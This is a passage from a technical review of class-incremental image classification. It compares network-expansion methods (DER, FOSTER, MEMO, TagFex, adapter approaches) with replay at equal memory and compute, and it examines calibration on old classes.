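When task 6 arrives, DER freezes the five existing backbones. It then adds a sixth, which starts as a copy of the fifth so that it need not learn basic features again. Every image passes through all six, and DER joins their outputs end to end:

$$u = [F_1(x), F_2(x), \dots, F_6(x)]$$

Yan and colleagues used ResNet-18, which is larger than the ResNet-32 used in most CIFAR-100 experiments despite having fewer layers. Each task's network turns an image into 512 numbers, so without pruning $u$ has 3,072 numbers after task 6 and 5,120 after task 10. A single linear classifier takes all of these numbers as input and chooses among all classes so far. After task 10, with 100 classes, it has 512,000 weights.

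DER still uses replay, training the new backbone and the classifier on the new task's images together with the exemplars (2,000 in the standard CIFAR-100 setup). The main loss, $L_{\text{cls}}$, is cross-entropy on this pool. This loss alone does little to make the new backbone learn features that the old ones already supply. DER therefore adds a temporary auxiliary classifier that uses only the new backbone's output. In task 6 this classifier has eleven outputs, one for each new class and one for all the old classes combined. To achieve a low auxiliary loss, $L_{\text{aux}}$, the new backbone has to separate maples from the other new classes and from all the old ones, but it doesn't have to distinguish old classes, such as oak and bus, from each other.

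The full training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_a L_{\text{aux}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparse}}$$

where $\lambda_a$ is 0 in the first task and 1 afterwards. The last term controls the network's size.

### Pruning, then a new classifier

Ten ResNet-18 backbones have about 112 million parameters, against 11.2 million for one. DER reduces this by removing channels, the separate feature maps that each convolutional layer computes. It multiplies every channel of the new backbone by a learned mask value

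$$m = \sigma(s\,e)$$

where $e$ is a trainable number, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $s$ sets how sharp the function is. At the start of each pass over the data, $s$ is close to zero, so every mask value is close to 0.5 and all channels are active. As $s$ grows during the pass, the values move towards 0 or 1.

The sparsity loss is the share of the backbone's weights still in use:

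$$L_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{\sum_l K_l\,\|m_{l-1}\|_1\,\|m_l\|_1}{\sum_l K_l\,c_{l-1}\,c_l}$$

Here $c_l$ is the number of channels in layer $l$, $\|m_l\|_1$ is the sum of their mask values, and $K_l$ is the size of the layer's filters. Each filter connects a channel in one layer to a channel in the next, so keeping half the channels in every layer leaves about a quarter of the weights. After training, DER deletes the channels whose mask is 0.

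On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, pruning cut the average network size over the stages from 61.6 million parameters to 5.0 million, less than half the size of a single ResNet-18. Average accuracy over the stages fell only from 75.4% to 74.6%. The savings apply to storage and prediction but not to training, because each new backbone starts training at full size.

DER then resets the classifier to random weights and retrains it alone for 30 passes on a class-balanced subset of the available data. This is EEIL's balanced fine-tuning, restricted to the final layer. In task 10, the subset has about 22 images per class, or 2,200 in all, to train a classifier that would have 512,000 weights without pruning.

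### What freezing protects

Backbone 1 produces the same numbers for a photograph of an oak after task 10 as after task 1. Yan and colleagues tested how well features last by fitting a classifier on all the data seen so far and measuring its accuracy within each task's own classes. Compared with when the network first learned the task, this accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points under WA, the weight-aligning method, and 4.1 points under iCaRL. It rose by an average of 1.4 points under DER, because later backbones add features that also help with old classes.

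The final layer has no such protection. The oak logit is a sum over backbones,

$$z_{\text{oak}} = b_{\text{oak}} + \sum_{t} w_{\text{oak},t}\cdot F_t(x)$$

and although $F_1(x)$ never changes, the retrained classifier learns every weight $w_{\text{oak},t}$ again from about 22 stored oaks.

Freezing the old backbones also doesn't improve how a new backbone responds to old classes. Backbone 6 trains on 500 images of each new class but only 40 of each old one, and it can memorise those 40. Suppose oak is an old class and maple a new one. For a stored oak image, backbones 1 to 5 together might favour oak over maple by 1 logit, and backbone 6 might favour oak by 4. For an oak image outside the memory, the old backbones might still favour oak by 1 while backbone 6 favours maple by 2, so the network predicts maple even though its old features are unchanged. The old backbones can't be relied on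 to correct this, because they were trained without any maples.

To estimate how much the limited classifier data lowers accuracy, Yan and colleagues retrained the classifier on all the old images. Accuracy averaged over the stages rose from 74.6% to 76.1%, compared with 80.4% for joint training. So complete classifier data would recover about a quarter of the shortfall, and the rest comes from the features. Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on single-backbone replay and found a much larger gain of 20 points, although they measured final accuracy after five tasks.

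Networks that grow with each task also still favour recent classes. On ImageNet-100, Ma and Zhu found that DER and two of its successors recognised fewer images of the earliest classes than of later ones. Their Temporal-Adjusted Loss raised DER's final accuracy on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, by about 3 points.

### DER's results in 2021

On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, a version without the extra backbones or the auxiliary loss averaged 61.8% accuracy across stages and ended at 40.8%. Adding a backbone per task gave most of the gain, raising these figures to 73.3% and 63.1%. The auxiliary loss raised them further, to 75.4% and 65.3%.

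Yan and colleagues reran the main replay methods with ResNet-18, which is why the figures below are higher than the ResNet-32 results in the previous section. They are stage averages with 2,000 exemplars:

| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 71.1% | 65.3% | 61.2% | 56.1% |
| BiC | 73.1% | 68.8% | 66.5% | 62.1% |
| WA | 72.8% | 69.5% | 67.3% | 64.3% |
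| DER, pruned | 75.6% | 74.6% | 74.0% | 72.1% |
| DER, unpruned | 76.8% | 75.4% | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Joint training | 80.4% | 80.4% | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The replay methods lose accuracy quickly as the tasks get smaller and more numerous, while DER loses only 3 to 4 points when the number of tasks rises from 5 to 50. DER's lead was smaller with ResNet-32 and ten tasks, where it averaged 71.3% unpruned and 69.4% pruned, against 67.3% for WA.

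DER's lead over WA was smaller still on the full ImageNet. After ten tasks of 100 classes, final accuracy was 58.6% for pruned DER, 60.2% for unpruned DER and 55.6% for WA. Accuracy averaged over all stages was 66.7% for pruned DER and 65.7% for WA. The pruned network averaged 14.5 million parameters, more than a single ResNet-18.

### FOSTER: grow, then compress

Without pruning, DER grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *FOSTER*, also object that old backbones were never trained on new classes, so they may contribute only noise when the network has to recognise those classes. FOSTER never has more than two backbones.

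The idea comes from gradient boosting, in which each new model learns to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. FOSTER freezes the old model, adds one backbone $\phi$ and trains it so that the sum of the two is right:

$$z_{\text{old}} = z_{\text{frozen}} + W_o^\top\phi(x), \qquad z_{\text{new}} = W_n^\top\phi(x)$$

The new backbone produces the new-class logits by itself and adds a correction to the frozen model's logits for old classes. For example, if the frozen model uses stripes but not ears to recognise tigers and cats, the new backbone can add features that detect ears.

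Three further measures counter the shortage of old images:

- During training, FOSTER scales down the old-class logits relative to the new ones, so the network has to produce larger old-class logits to fit the labels. For 22 and 500 images per class, the paper's formula gives factors of about 0.4 and 0.6 with its CIFAR-100 setting.
- An auxiliary classifier on the new backbone has to recognise every class, old ones included. DER's lumps the old classes together.
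- A distillation loss keeps the combined model's old-class outputs close to those of the frozen model.

FOSTER then distils the two-backbone model into a single backbone, giving classes with few images more weight. Wang and colleagues report a negligible loss of accuracy from this compression, but it loses DER's guarantee. The compressed backbone relearns its features for oaks in every task from the exemplars, the new images and the larger model's outputs, so old features can drift again.

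On ten CIFAR-100 tasks with ResNet-32, Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy across stages of 72.9% for FOSTER and 69.7% for DER. On the full ImageNet, they report 68.3% for FOSTER and 66.7% for DER. However, Yan and colleagues give 66.7% as the result for pruned DER, and their unpruned version reached 68.8%. FOSTER therefore came close to unpruned DER on ImageNet, which is a good result because it used one backbone instead of ten.

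FOSTER depends heavily on exemplars. Wang and colleagues trained it on 50 classes, then added the other 50 in five tasks. Final accuracy was 53.5% with 5 exemplars per class and 71.4% with 200. In the same setting, removing both the auxiliary classifier and the distillation loss lowered accuracy by more than 3 points. Accuracy on new classes hardly changed, so the drop was almost entirely on old classes.

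### MEMO: share the early layers

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, asked whether each task needs a whole backbone. When they trained networks on CIFAR-100, the early layers received small gradients and barely changed during a new task, while the late layers changed a lot. They also trained ten DER-style backbones and compared their features on the same images. The early layers' features were very similar across all ten, but the late layers' differed. This fits the usual view that early layers detect general patterns such as edges and late layers respond to particular kinds of object.

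Their method, MEMO, keeps one shared set of early layers $\phi_g$ and adds only a new final block $\phi_s$ for each task:

$$u = [\phi_{s,1}(\phi_g(x)), \dots, \phi_{s,t}(\phi_g(x))]$$

After ten CIFAR-100 tasks with ResNet-32, MEMO has 3.62 million parameters and DER has 4.63 million. The saving is only 22% because the last block holds most of the network's parameters, about 0.35 million of the 0.46 million in one backbone, as calculated from the two totals. MEMO can use the saved memory to store 1,312 more CIFAR-100 exemplars.

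Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of the network to freeze and found that freezing the old final blocks always helped. Freezing the shared layers helped when the first task had 50 classes but hurt when it had 10, because training on 10 classes doesn't produce features general enough for the other 90. When the first task is small, the shared layers therefore have to keep training. This slightly changes the inputs to the frozen blocks after every task, so their outputs for the same image can change even though their weights do not.

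### TagFex: less redundant features

Separate backbones are useful only if they learn different things. In *Task-Agnostic Guided Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give an example where task 1 has red apples and green pears, and task 2 has red berries and green grapes. Colour is enough to solve either task, so both backbones may learn colour, and the network then has no good way to tell a red apple from a red berry. DER's auxiliary loss is supposed to prevent this, but Zheng and colleagues argue that there are too few old images for it to work reliably.

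The TagFex paper measured the overlap between backbones with centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two networks represent the same images, from 0 to 1. DER's backbones had an average similarity of about 0.35, and TagFex lowered this to about 0.2.

TagFex trains a separate network alongside the classifier without using any labels. This network learns to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for different images. Such training picks up shape and texture even where colour would be enough for classification. The network keeps training on each new task, with an extra loss that requires its current features to predict its earlier ones, so that it adds new features without losing old ones.

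Training then transfers this information to the new task backbone. An attention layer updates each position in the backbone's feature map using both that map and the label-free network's. A temporary classifier learns to predict the labels from the merged features. The main classifier then learns to match the temporary classifier's output probabilities on the current task, which pushes the richer features into the task backbone. At test time TagFex uses only the task backbones, so it is the same size as DER, but training takes more compute and the learner has to keep the label-free network for the next task.

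On ten CIFAR-100 tasks with ResNet-18, TagFex reached a final accuracy of 68.2%, compared with 64.4% for DER. It also beat DER on ten tasks of ImageNet-100 (70.8% versus 66.7%) and on the full ImageNet (61.5% versus 58.8%). Without the final transfer into the task backbone, TagFex scored 64.5% on CIFAR-100, about the same as DER. With the transfer, but with a label-free network that did not carry its learning from task to task, it scored 65.9%. These tests show that the extra features help, but not that lower similarity is the reason, since richer features could also raise accuracy within each task.

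A pruned version of TagFex averaged 11.6 million parameters on CIFAR-100 instead of 61.6 million and lost less than a point of final accuracy.

Ma and Zhu ran all four designs in one software toolbox in 2026, with 20 exemplars per class. Final accuracy after ten tasks was:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 45.4% | 24.4% | 50.1% |
| FOSTER | 49.3% | 20.9% | 52.6% |
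| MEMO | 51.7% | 35.0% | 54.8% |
| DER | 50.8% | 40.3% | 61.4% |
| TagFex | 56.0% | 41.7% | 66.7% |

TagFex performs best on all three datasets. FOSTER does worse than DER on all three, the reverse of most results in FOSTER's own paper, and worse than iCaRL on ImageNet-100. The absolute numbers may be unreliable, because DER's 40.3% on ImageNet-100 is 26 points below the figure from Zheng and colleagues. Both setups use the same type of backbone and end with the same number of exemplars. The memory grows in one and has a fixed size in the other, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

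### Small adapters on a pre-trained backbone

Copying a whole backbone for each task makes little sense when the backbone is a large pre-trained transformer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Expandable Subspace Ensemble for Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, replaced the copies with adapters, small trainable branches inside a frozen transformer. Their method is called EASE. In each of the transformer's blocks, an adapter adds a correction to the output of a layer called the MLP:

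$$x_{\text{out}} = \text{MLP}(x_{\text{in}}) + \sigma(x_{\text{in}}W_{\text{down}})\,W_{\text{up}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. $W_{\text{down}}$ reduces the 768 features to a much smaller number $r$, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands them back to 768. For a standard vision transformer with 12 blocks and $r = 16$, one task's adapters have $12 \times 2 \times 768 \times 16 \approx 295{,}000$ weights, compared with about 86 million in the backbone.

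EASE keeps its old adapters frozen and joins the features from all of them, as DER does with its networks. After ten tasks, the joined features form a vector of 7,680 numbers. Unlike DER, EASE stores no exemplars. It classifies with the average features of each class, called prototypes, as SimpleCIL does.

When task 6 adds an adapter, EASE has no oak examples from which to compute an oak prototype under that adapter, so it builds one from the new classes. It measures how similar oak is to each new class under the old adapters, turns the similarities into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the new classes' prototypes. If oak has a similarity of 0.8 to maple and 0.2 to each of the nine other new classes, the weights are 17% for maple and about 9% for each of the others. The synthetic oak prototype is therefore close to a plain average of the new classes' prototypes, and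 recognising real oaks probably depends mostly on the older adapters.

*Integrating Task-Specific and Universal Adapters for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) describes TUNA, which also trains an adapter per task but merges them into one universal adapter instead of joining all their features. For each test image, TUNA picks the task adapter with the most confident prediction and combines its result with the universal adapter's. To protect the classifier, it replays the mean and variance of each old class's features, which take far less space than images. A weakness of choosing by confidence is that TUNA will pick the maple adapter for an image of an oak if that adapter's prediction is the most confident.

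MILES, a design from Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), places the new parts outside the transformer. Each task gets a small side network that takes the frozen backbone's intermediate features as input, and a second module that pulls images towards their class prototype. MILES predicts the class with the nearest prototype, measuring each task's distances in that task's own feature space. These distances are comparable only if the spaces have similar scales, so MILES adds a loss that keeps the average distances of different tasks similar. DER's shared classifier faces another form of this problem, because parts trained on separate tasks must produce comparable scores.

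Jiang and colleagues also ran the older designs on the same pre-trained transformer. DER, FOSTER and plain replay kept 20 exemplars per class, or 2 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers find hard. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The figures are stage averages over ten tasks:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
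| Prototypes only, no training | 87.9% | 71.8% | 59.0% |
| Plain replay | 85.1% | 76.4% | 39.3% |
| DER | 88.5% | 78.9% | 43.6% |
| FOSTER | 89.8% | 79.9% | 46.7% |
| EASE | 92.1% | 81.8% | 59.1% |
| TUNA | 91.1% | 84.2% | 61.3% |
| MILES | 93.9% | 84.9% | 62.3% |

On CIFAR-100, DER with ten full transformers and 2,000 exemplars beats untrained prototypes by less than a point. On ImageNet-A, with only about 30 training images per class, it does 15 points worse, probably because training a transformer on so few images destroys more useful features than it adds. Extra capacity helps most on ImageNet-R, whose images look least like ordinary photographs. DER relies on expansion to supply most of the features, but a pre-trained backbone already has most of them, and a small correction per task does better than a new network.

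The comparison probably favours MILES, since Jiang and colleagues left the other methods' own settings at their defaults. Long sequences are harder for some adapter methods. With fifty CIFAR-100 tasks of two classes each, EASE's accuracy drops to 84.3%, below DER's 86.0%, while TUNA stays at 91.1% and MILES reaches 91.9%. EASE may do worse here because it has to build every missing prototype from just two new classes.

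Adapters save storage but not necessarily computing time. EASE has only 87.4 million parameters, but it runs the whole transformer once for every adapter. Jiang and colleagues found that it therefore needs about as much computation per prediction as DER. MILES runs the transformer once per image and adds only the small side networks.

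## Do growing networks beat replay when both get the same memory?

The usual comparison gives every method the same number of exemplars but ignores the size of the network. Zheng and colleagues, for example, allowed 2,000 images on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 and 20,000 on the full ImageNet. After ten CIFAR-100 tasks, DER keeps ten ResNet-32 backbones with 4.6 million parameters in total, while a replay method keeps one with 0.46 million. Under these conditions, the 2023 survey by Zhou and colleagues reported a final accuracy of 58.6% for DER and 41.0% for plain replay. But a replay method given the same total storage as DER could have used the extra space for more images.

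### The price of a backbone in images

Zhou and colleagues worked out an exchange rate in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*. A ResNet-32 has 463,504 parameters of 4 bytes each, and a CIFAR image takes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 bytes:

$$\frac{463{,}504 \times 4}{3{,}072} \approx 603$$

DER's nine extra backbones therefore take up about as much memory as 5,430 images. With the same total of 23.5 MB, a replay learner can store 7,431 exemplars instead of 2,000, or 74 per class after the last task instead of 20. Networks take up three quarters of DER's memory and 7% of the replay learner's.

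Expansion uses more memory per class as tasks get smaller. With ten classes per task, a new backbone takes as much memory as 60 images for each new class. With two classes per task, it takes as much as about 300 of the 500 images in each class. Over fifty two-class tasks, replay could store more than 60% of the training set in the memory that DER's backbones use.

Replay can store fewer exemplars per class when images are large. An ImageNet image cropped to 224 × 224 pixels takes 49 times as much space as a CIFAR image, while the ResNet-18 that researchers use for ImageNet is only 24 times as large as a ResNet-32. One ResNet-18 takes as much memory as 297 of the cropped images. On ten tasks of ImageNet-100, replay can store 47 exemplars per class, which is under 4% of the class's training images, compared with 74 per class, or 15%, on CIFAR-100.

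### Accuracy at equal memory

The 2023 survey gave each method as many exemplars as would bring its storage up to DER's. The table shows final accuracy, with the usual 2,000 exemplars in the first column of results and equal memory in the others:

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks, equal exemplars | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks, equal memory | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks, equal memory | ImageNet-100, 10 tasks, equal memory |
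|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 41.0% | 55.6% | 61.1% | 53.7% |
| iCaRL | 49.5% | 58.5% | 61.9% | 51.6% |
| BiC | 50.8% | 59.6% | 61.0% | 62.0% |
| WA | 52.3% | 59.3% | 63.2% | 62.1% |
| FOSTER | 53.2% | 59.4% | 62.8% | 59.9% |
| MEMO | 58.5% | 62.0% | 63.0% | 64.1% |
| DER | 58.6% | 60.3% | 57.9% | 67.1% |

On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, DER's lead over plain replay falls from 17.6 points to 4.7 when the methods get the same memory, and its lead over iCaRL falls from 9.1 to 1.7. The 1.7-point lead means little, because DER's result differs by 1.7 points between the matched and unmatched comparisons, even though it had 2,000 exemplars and ten ResNet-32 backbones in both.

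With twenty tasks, DER does worse than every replay method in the table. Its nineteen extra backbones take as much memory as 11,466 images, so the replay learners store 13,466 images, more than a quarter of the training set. Each DER backbone learns from only five new classes and a small sample of the old ones.

On ImageNet-100, DER still leads plain replay by 13 points and the best bias-correcting method by 5. The gaps are wider on the full ImageNet, where Zhou and colleagues report 58.3% for DER, 43.2% for WA and 39.4% for plain replay. Nine backbones there use only as much memory as 2,672 images, or fewer than three for each of the 1,000 classes, so comparing methods at equal memory is almost the same as comparing them with equal numbers of exemplars.

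The memory budgets match exactly only after the last task. Replay has room for all its exemplars from the beginning, while DER adds one backbone at a time, so replay has more memory in the earlier stages. This favours replay, most clearly in results averaged over stages.

MEMO does well on CIFAR-100 because it shares its early layers between tasks and can use the memory this saves to store more exemplars. Zhou and colleagues tried copying the middle layers for each task as well as the last ones. With the same number of exemplars, this raised accuracy slightly, but using the memory those copies take up for more exemplars worked better.

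### Smaller budgets

Ten ResNet-32 backbones fit only in a large budget. To compare methods at smaller ones, Zhou and colleagues gave DER smaller backbones and left replay with one ResNet-32:

| Total memory | Exemplars for replay | DER's ten backbones | Exemplars for DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 MB | 2,000 | Two-layer networks | 2,096 |
| 12.4 MB | 3,634 | ResNet-14 | 2,000 |
| 16.0 MB | 4,900 | ResNet-20 | 2,000 |
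| 19.8 MB | 6,165 | ResNet-26 | 2,000 |
| 23.5 MB | 7,431 | ResNet-32 | 2,000 |

Replay beats DER at 7.6 MB. Average accuracy across stages, calculated from the paper's accuracy-per-megabyte figures, is about 54% for DER, 58% for plain replay and 65% for WA. At this budget DER uses a two-layer network, which is too weak to learn even the first task well. At 12.4 MB, DER with ResNet-14 backbones does better than the replay methods, so the crossover on this split lies between those two budgets.

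DER's lead after the crossover is small. Zhou and colleagues measured the area under each method's curve of accuracy against memory. Dividing that area by the memory range gives a mean accuracy over all budgets of roughly 66% for plain replay, 67.5% for DER, and 68% for both iCaRL and MEMO. Someone who didn't know the budget in advance would have little reason to prefer DER over iCaRL on this dataset.

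They found no crossover on ImageNet-100, which they split into a first task of 50 classes and ten more tasks of five classes each. At the smallest budget, 329 MB, DER used four-layer networks and averaged roughly 63% accuracy across stages, about level with WA at 64% and far ahead of plain replay at 45%. At about 755 MB, DER could use ResNet-18 backbones, and its final accuracy was 70.3%, against 58.0% for WA.

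### Why extra exemplars help less and less

Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, varied the memory from 20 exemplars per class to all 500 on ten CIFAR-100 tasks with ResNet-32:

| Exemplars per class | 20 | 40 | 80 | 200 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.6% | 56.8% | 63.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| WA | 61.3% | 63.9% | 66.2% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 74.1% |
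| DER | 64.0% | 67.3% | 70.1% | 74.6% | 75.6% | 75.9% |
| FOSTER | 66.2% | 65.6% | 67.7% | 73.5% | 77.3% | 78.1% |

The paper describes these figures as accuracy after the final task, but they are probably averages over stages. It reports 26.1% for replay with no exemplars, whereas a network that knew only the newest ten classes could not score above 10% after the final task.

DER with 20 exemplars per class takes as much memory as replay with 74. Replay with 80 scores 63.8% and DER with 20 scores 64.0%. This is close to a tie and agrees with the survey's matched results.

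Between 20 and 40 exemplars per class, each extra exemplar adds about 0.4 points to replay's accuracy, compared with 0.02 points between 200 and 400. One reason is that a new image mostly resembles the images of its class already in memory. In the bound that Gong and colleagues derived, halving the term for sampling error takes about four times as many exemplars. Class imbalance also shrinks quickly at first. In task 10, a new class has 22 times as many images as an old one when the memory holds 2,000 exemplars, but only 6 times as many when it holds 7,431, so later additions have less bias to remove.

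Network size also limits replay methods, because a single ResNet-32 cannot make full use of the data, however much the learner keeps. Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing the ResNet-32 with a ResNet-44, 56 or 110 and storing fewer exemplars to keep total memory fixed. At 23.5 MB, the larger network was a better use of memory than more images. At 12.4 MB, neither was consistently better.

This suggests that the matched comparisons underrate replay at large budgets, because they restrict it to a network of 0.46 million parameters. Part of DER's advantage there may come from having more parameters, which a replay learner could also use.

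Another weakness of replay with a large memory is that continuing from the previous weights can work less well than retraining from scratch. When Cho and colleagues kept 400 exemplars per class, retraining from scratch at every task reached 78.9%, while continuing from the previous weights reached 75.7%. They attribute the difference to loss of plasticity, meaning that the network becomes worse at learning new classes.

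The proposed remedy, Weight Space Consolidation, trains on the new task for a while, then moves the 80% of weights with the weakest gradient signal halfway back to their values before the task. It averages the network's weights over the rest of training. With 200 exemplars per class, this raised a single ResNet-32 to 74.5% accuracy, the same as DER with ten backbones and the same number of exemplars. Training took about as long as plain replay.

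### Merging backbones and spending the savings on images

A learner can also split its memory budget between network growth and replay. GRACE, presented in *Grow, Assess, Compress* (Garcia-Castañeda, Irureta and colleagues, 2026), adds a backbone for each task, as DER does. Whether it keeps the new backbone depends on how full the most recent retained backbone is. GRACE measures this by the retained backbone's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that its features occupy.

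If the rank is above a threshold, GRACE freezes the old backbone permanently and keeps the new one beside it. Otherwise it merges the two by distillation, starting from a weighted average of their weights. Each merge damages old knowledge a little, so GRACE lowers the threshold after every merge to make expansion more likely next time.

On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, GRACE ended with five backbones instead of ten. With 2,000 exemplars its final accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as DER's 60.5%. The five missing backbones then paid for 3,017 more exemplars. At equal memory, the final accuracies were:

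| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-100, 10 tasks | ImageNet-100, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 56.4% | 60.8% | 53.6% | 55.0% |
| FOSTER | 60.3% | 63.3% | 61.2% | 59.8% |
| MEMO | 61.6% | 62.1% | 65.1% | 60.6% |
| DER | 60.5% | 56.9% | 67.0% | 64.6% |
| GRACE | 65.3% | 65.2% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

GRACE leads in every column, by 1.9 to 4.2 points over the next best method. The other results follow the survey's pattern, with DER ahead of replay on ImageNet-100 and behind it on CIFAR-100 split into twenty tasks. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced GRACE and uses a single class order, so the smaller margins may not hold up elsewhere.

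When GRACE's merging step omitted the weighted starting point, accuracy on ten CIFAR-100 tasks dropped from 60.8% to 47.6%, even with both forms of distillation.

### The exchange rate is not fixed

The figure of 603 images holds only if DER keeps every parameter. In Yan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, pruned DER was on average smaller than a single ResNet-18, so it took up less memory than the replay methods it beat.

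Zhou and colleagues left pruning out of their version of DER. They write that it had little effect on the parameter count and lowered accuracy, and that Yan and colleagues had not released the pruning code. If pruning works as well as Yan and colleagues reported, the matched results above overstate how much memory expansion needs.

The rate also assumes uncompressed images and 32-bit weights. Suppose JPEG compression made each ImageNet image ten times smaller without hurting training. DER's nine extra backbones on ImageNet-100 would then take as much memory as about 26,700 images, so replay could store 287 images per class. In Cho and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-100, replay with 300 images per class scored 76.9% and DER with 20 scored 72.0%, so replay would beat DER.

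But DER could store its weights in 8 bits instead of 32. Nine backbones would then take as much memory as 6,700 compressed images, which would give replay 87 images per class. Replay scored 68.5% with 100 per class, so DER would be ahead again if the coarser weights didn't reduce its accuracy. The way weights and images are stored can therefore reverse the ranking.

### Computing time, prediction and privacy

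DER must run every training image through all its frozen backbones. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. In task 10, DER then does the equivalent of 12 forward passes on each of 7,000 images, while replay with 7,431 exemplars does the equivalent of 3 on each of 12,431. DER needs a little over twice as much computation as replay in that task, and about 1.5 times as much over all ten tasks.

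This roughly agrees with the measurements of Zhou and colleagues, who found that plain replay was the fastest and that the other methods' running times were on a similar scale. Some methods are much slower. Cho and colleagues found that FOSTER, which trains a second network and then distils the pair into one, took four to five times as long to train as replay.

Cho and colleagues argue that computing time is scarcer than storage. They quote cloud prices of over $30 an hour for a machine with eight A100 graphics processors and under $25 a month for a terabyte of storage. At those prices, storing all 1.28 million ImageNet training images uncompressed would cost less than $5 a month, about as much as ten minutes on the machine. A limit of 2,000 stored images makes sense for a small device that has to learn on its own, but makes little sense for a data centre.

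They compared accuracy with training time but, like the other studies here, did not give every method the same amount of time. So it is unclear how accurate replay would be if it could use DER's extra computation for more training or a larger network.

DER and replay also differ in compute and memory after training. DER runs ten backbones for each prediction, while replay runs one. A replay learner needs its exemplars only during training, so if training happens on a server, the deployed replay model takes 1.75 MB on the CIFAR-100 split, compared with 17.7 MB for DER.

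Privacy rules can forbid a learner from storing images, so it cannot use memory for exemplars instead of extra parameters. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, Cho and colleagues report accuracies without exemplars of 53.4% for DER, 44.0% for MEMO, 42.1% for WA and 26.1% for plain replay. Frozen backbones clearly help in this setting, but DER still scores more than 10 points lower than it does with 20 exemplars per class.

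### Pre-trained backbones change the prices

L2P, which trains small prompts for a frozen pre-trained transformer and stores no images, has 85.7 million parameters in the 2023 survey. These parameters take as much space as 112,000 CIFAR images, more than twice the training set. At equal memory, a replay learner could keep every image, so forgetting would not be a problem. It would probably still be less accurate than L2P if it trained a small network from scratch, since Zhao and colleagues reached only 70.1% with joint training of a ResNet-32, against L2P's 83.4%.

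If both learners start from the same transformer, only the memory each one adds matters. Each full copy of the transformer, which DER adds for every task, again takes as much memory as 112,000 CIFAR images. An EASE adapter has about 295,000 weights and takes as much memory as 384 CIFAR images or 8 ImageNet images. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, EASE beat plain replay by 7 points on ten CIFAR-100 tasks. Replay's 2,000 images take more than half as much space as EASE's ten adapters.

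*CIFNet* (2025) also says that EASE and similar methods achieve strong accuracy with much less computation, although EASE takes about as much computation as DER to make a prediction.

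## How confident is the model about old classes, and how often is it right?

After its last task, a replay-trained network is fairly confident on exemplars, unseen images of old classes, and unseen images of the newest classes. Its accuracy is near perfect on the exemplars and high on the newest classes, but low on the unseen images of old classes.

*T-CIL* (Hwang, Kim and Whang, 2025) compared accuracy on exemplars and test images for ER and DER on the ten-task CIFAR-100 split, with 2,000 exemplars. After task 10, both networks classified almost 100% of the exemplars correctly. Random cropping and flipping during training did not prevent this memorisation, and neither did DER's frozen backbones.

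On test images, both networks did better on the newest classes than on old ones. ER's accuracy on new classes was 38 points higher than on old classes after task 5 and 60 points higher after task 10. Plain replay ended at 41.0% accuracy on the same split in the 2023 survey by Zhou and colleagues. Combining that figure with the 60-point gap gives roughly 95% accuracy on the ten newest classes and 35% on the ninety old ones.

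Hwang and colleagues also note that the network is very confident on exemplars. Since it is nearly always right about them, it is well calibrated on them, and a check that used only exemplars would show almost no miscalibration.

### How the gap opens

The clearest figures for old classes are in *MT-CC*, which uses replay in much the same set-up. They follow the test images of the first task through the rest of training. Each cell gives accuracy, then average confidence:

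| Dataset | After the first task | After the middle task | After the last task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8% / 96.1% | 72.7% / 92.1% | 20.4% / 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% / 92.6% | 42.4% / 79.1% | 30.8% / 75.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 70.6% / 88.5% | 9.1% / 68.7% | 4.7% / 69.8% |

After the first task, when these images belong to the newest classes, the network is overconfident by 7 points on CIFAR-100 and slightly underconfident on CIFAR-10. By the end of training, when the same images belong to old classes, it is overconfident by 44 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, where the memory holds only 200 exemplars, it classifies about one image in five correctly, with an average confidence of 91%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy halves between the middle and the end of training, while confidence rises by one point.

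The first column is only a rough guide to how the network treats new classes later on, because the network chooses among ten classes after task 1 of CIFAR-100 and among a hundred after task 10. *MT-CC* also compares all ten tasks at the end of training, and the gap is still generally larger for old tasks than for the newest one. Most tasks' gaps widened after the network moved on to later tasks, though at different speeds and not always steadily.

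### Lower confidence, worse calibration

*DATS* (Serra and Buettner, 2025) plots the average confidence for each task at the end of training on two datasets, and on both, confidence is clearly higher on the newest task than on the earlier ones. This seems to conflict with the results above, since one might expect a network that is less sure about old classes to be less overconfident about them.

The two findings are consistent because accuracy falls much further than confidence. For the first CIFAR-100 task, confidence fell by 17.5 points during training and accuracy fell by 54.8 points. To be as well calibrated as it was after task 1, the network would have needed an average confidence of about 38% on these images, but its average was 75%.

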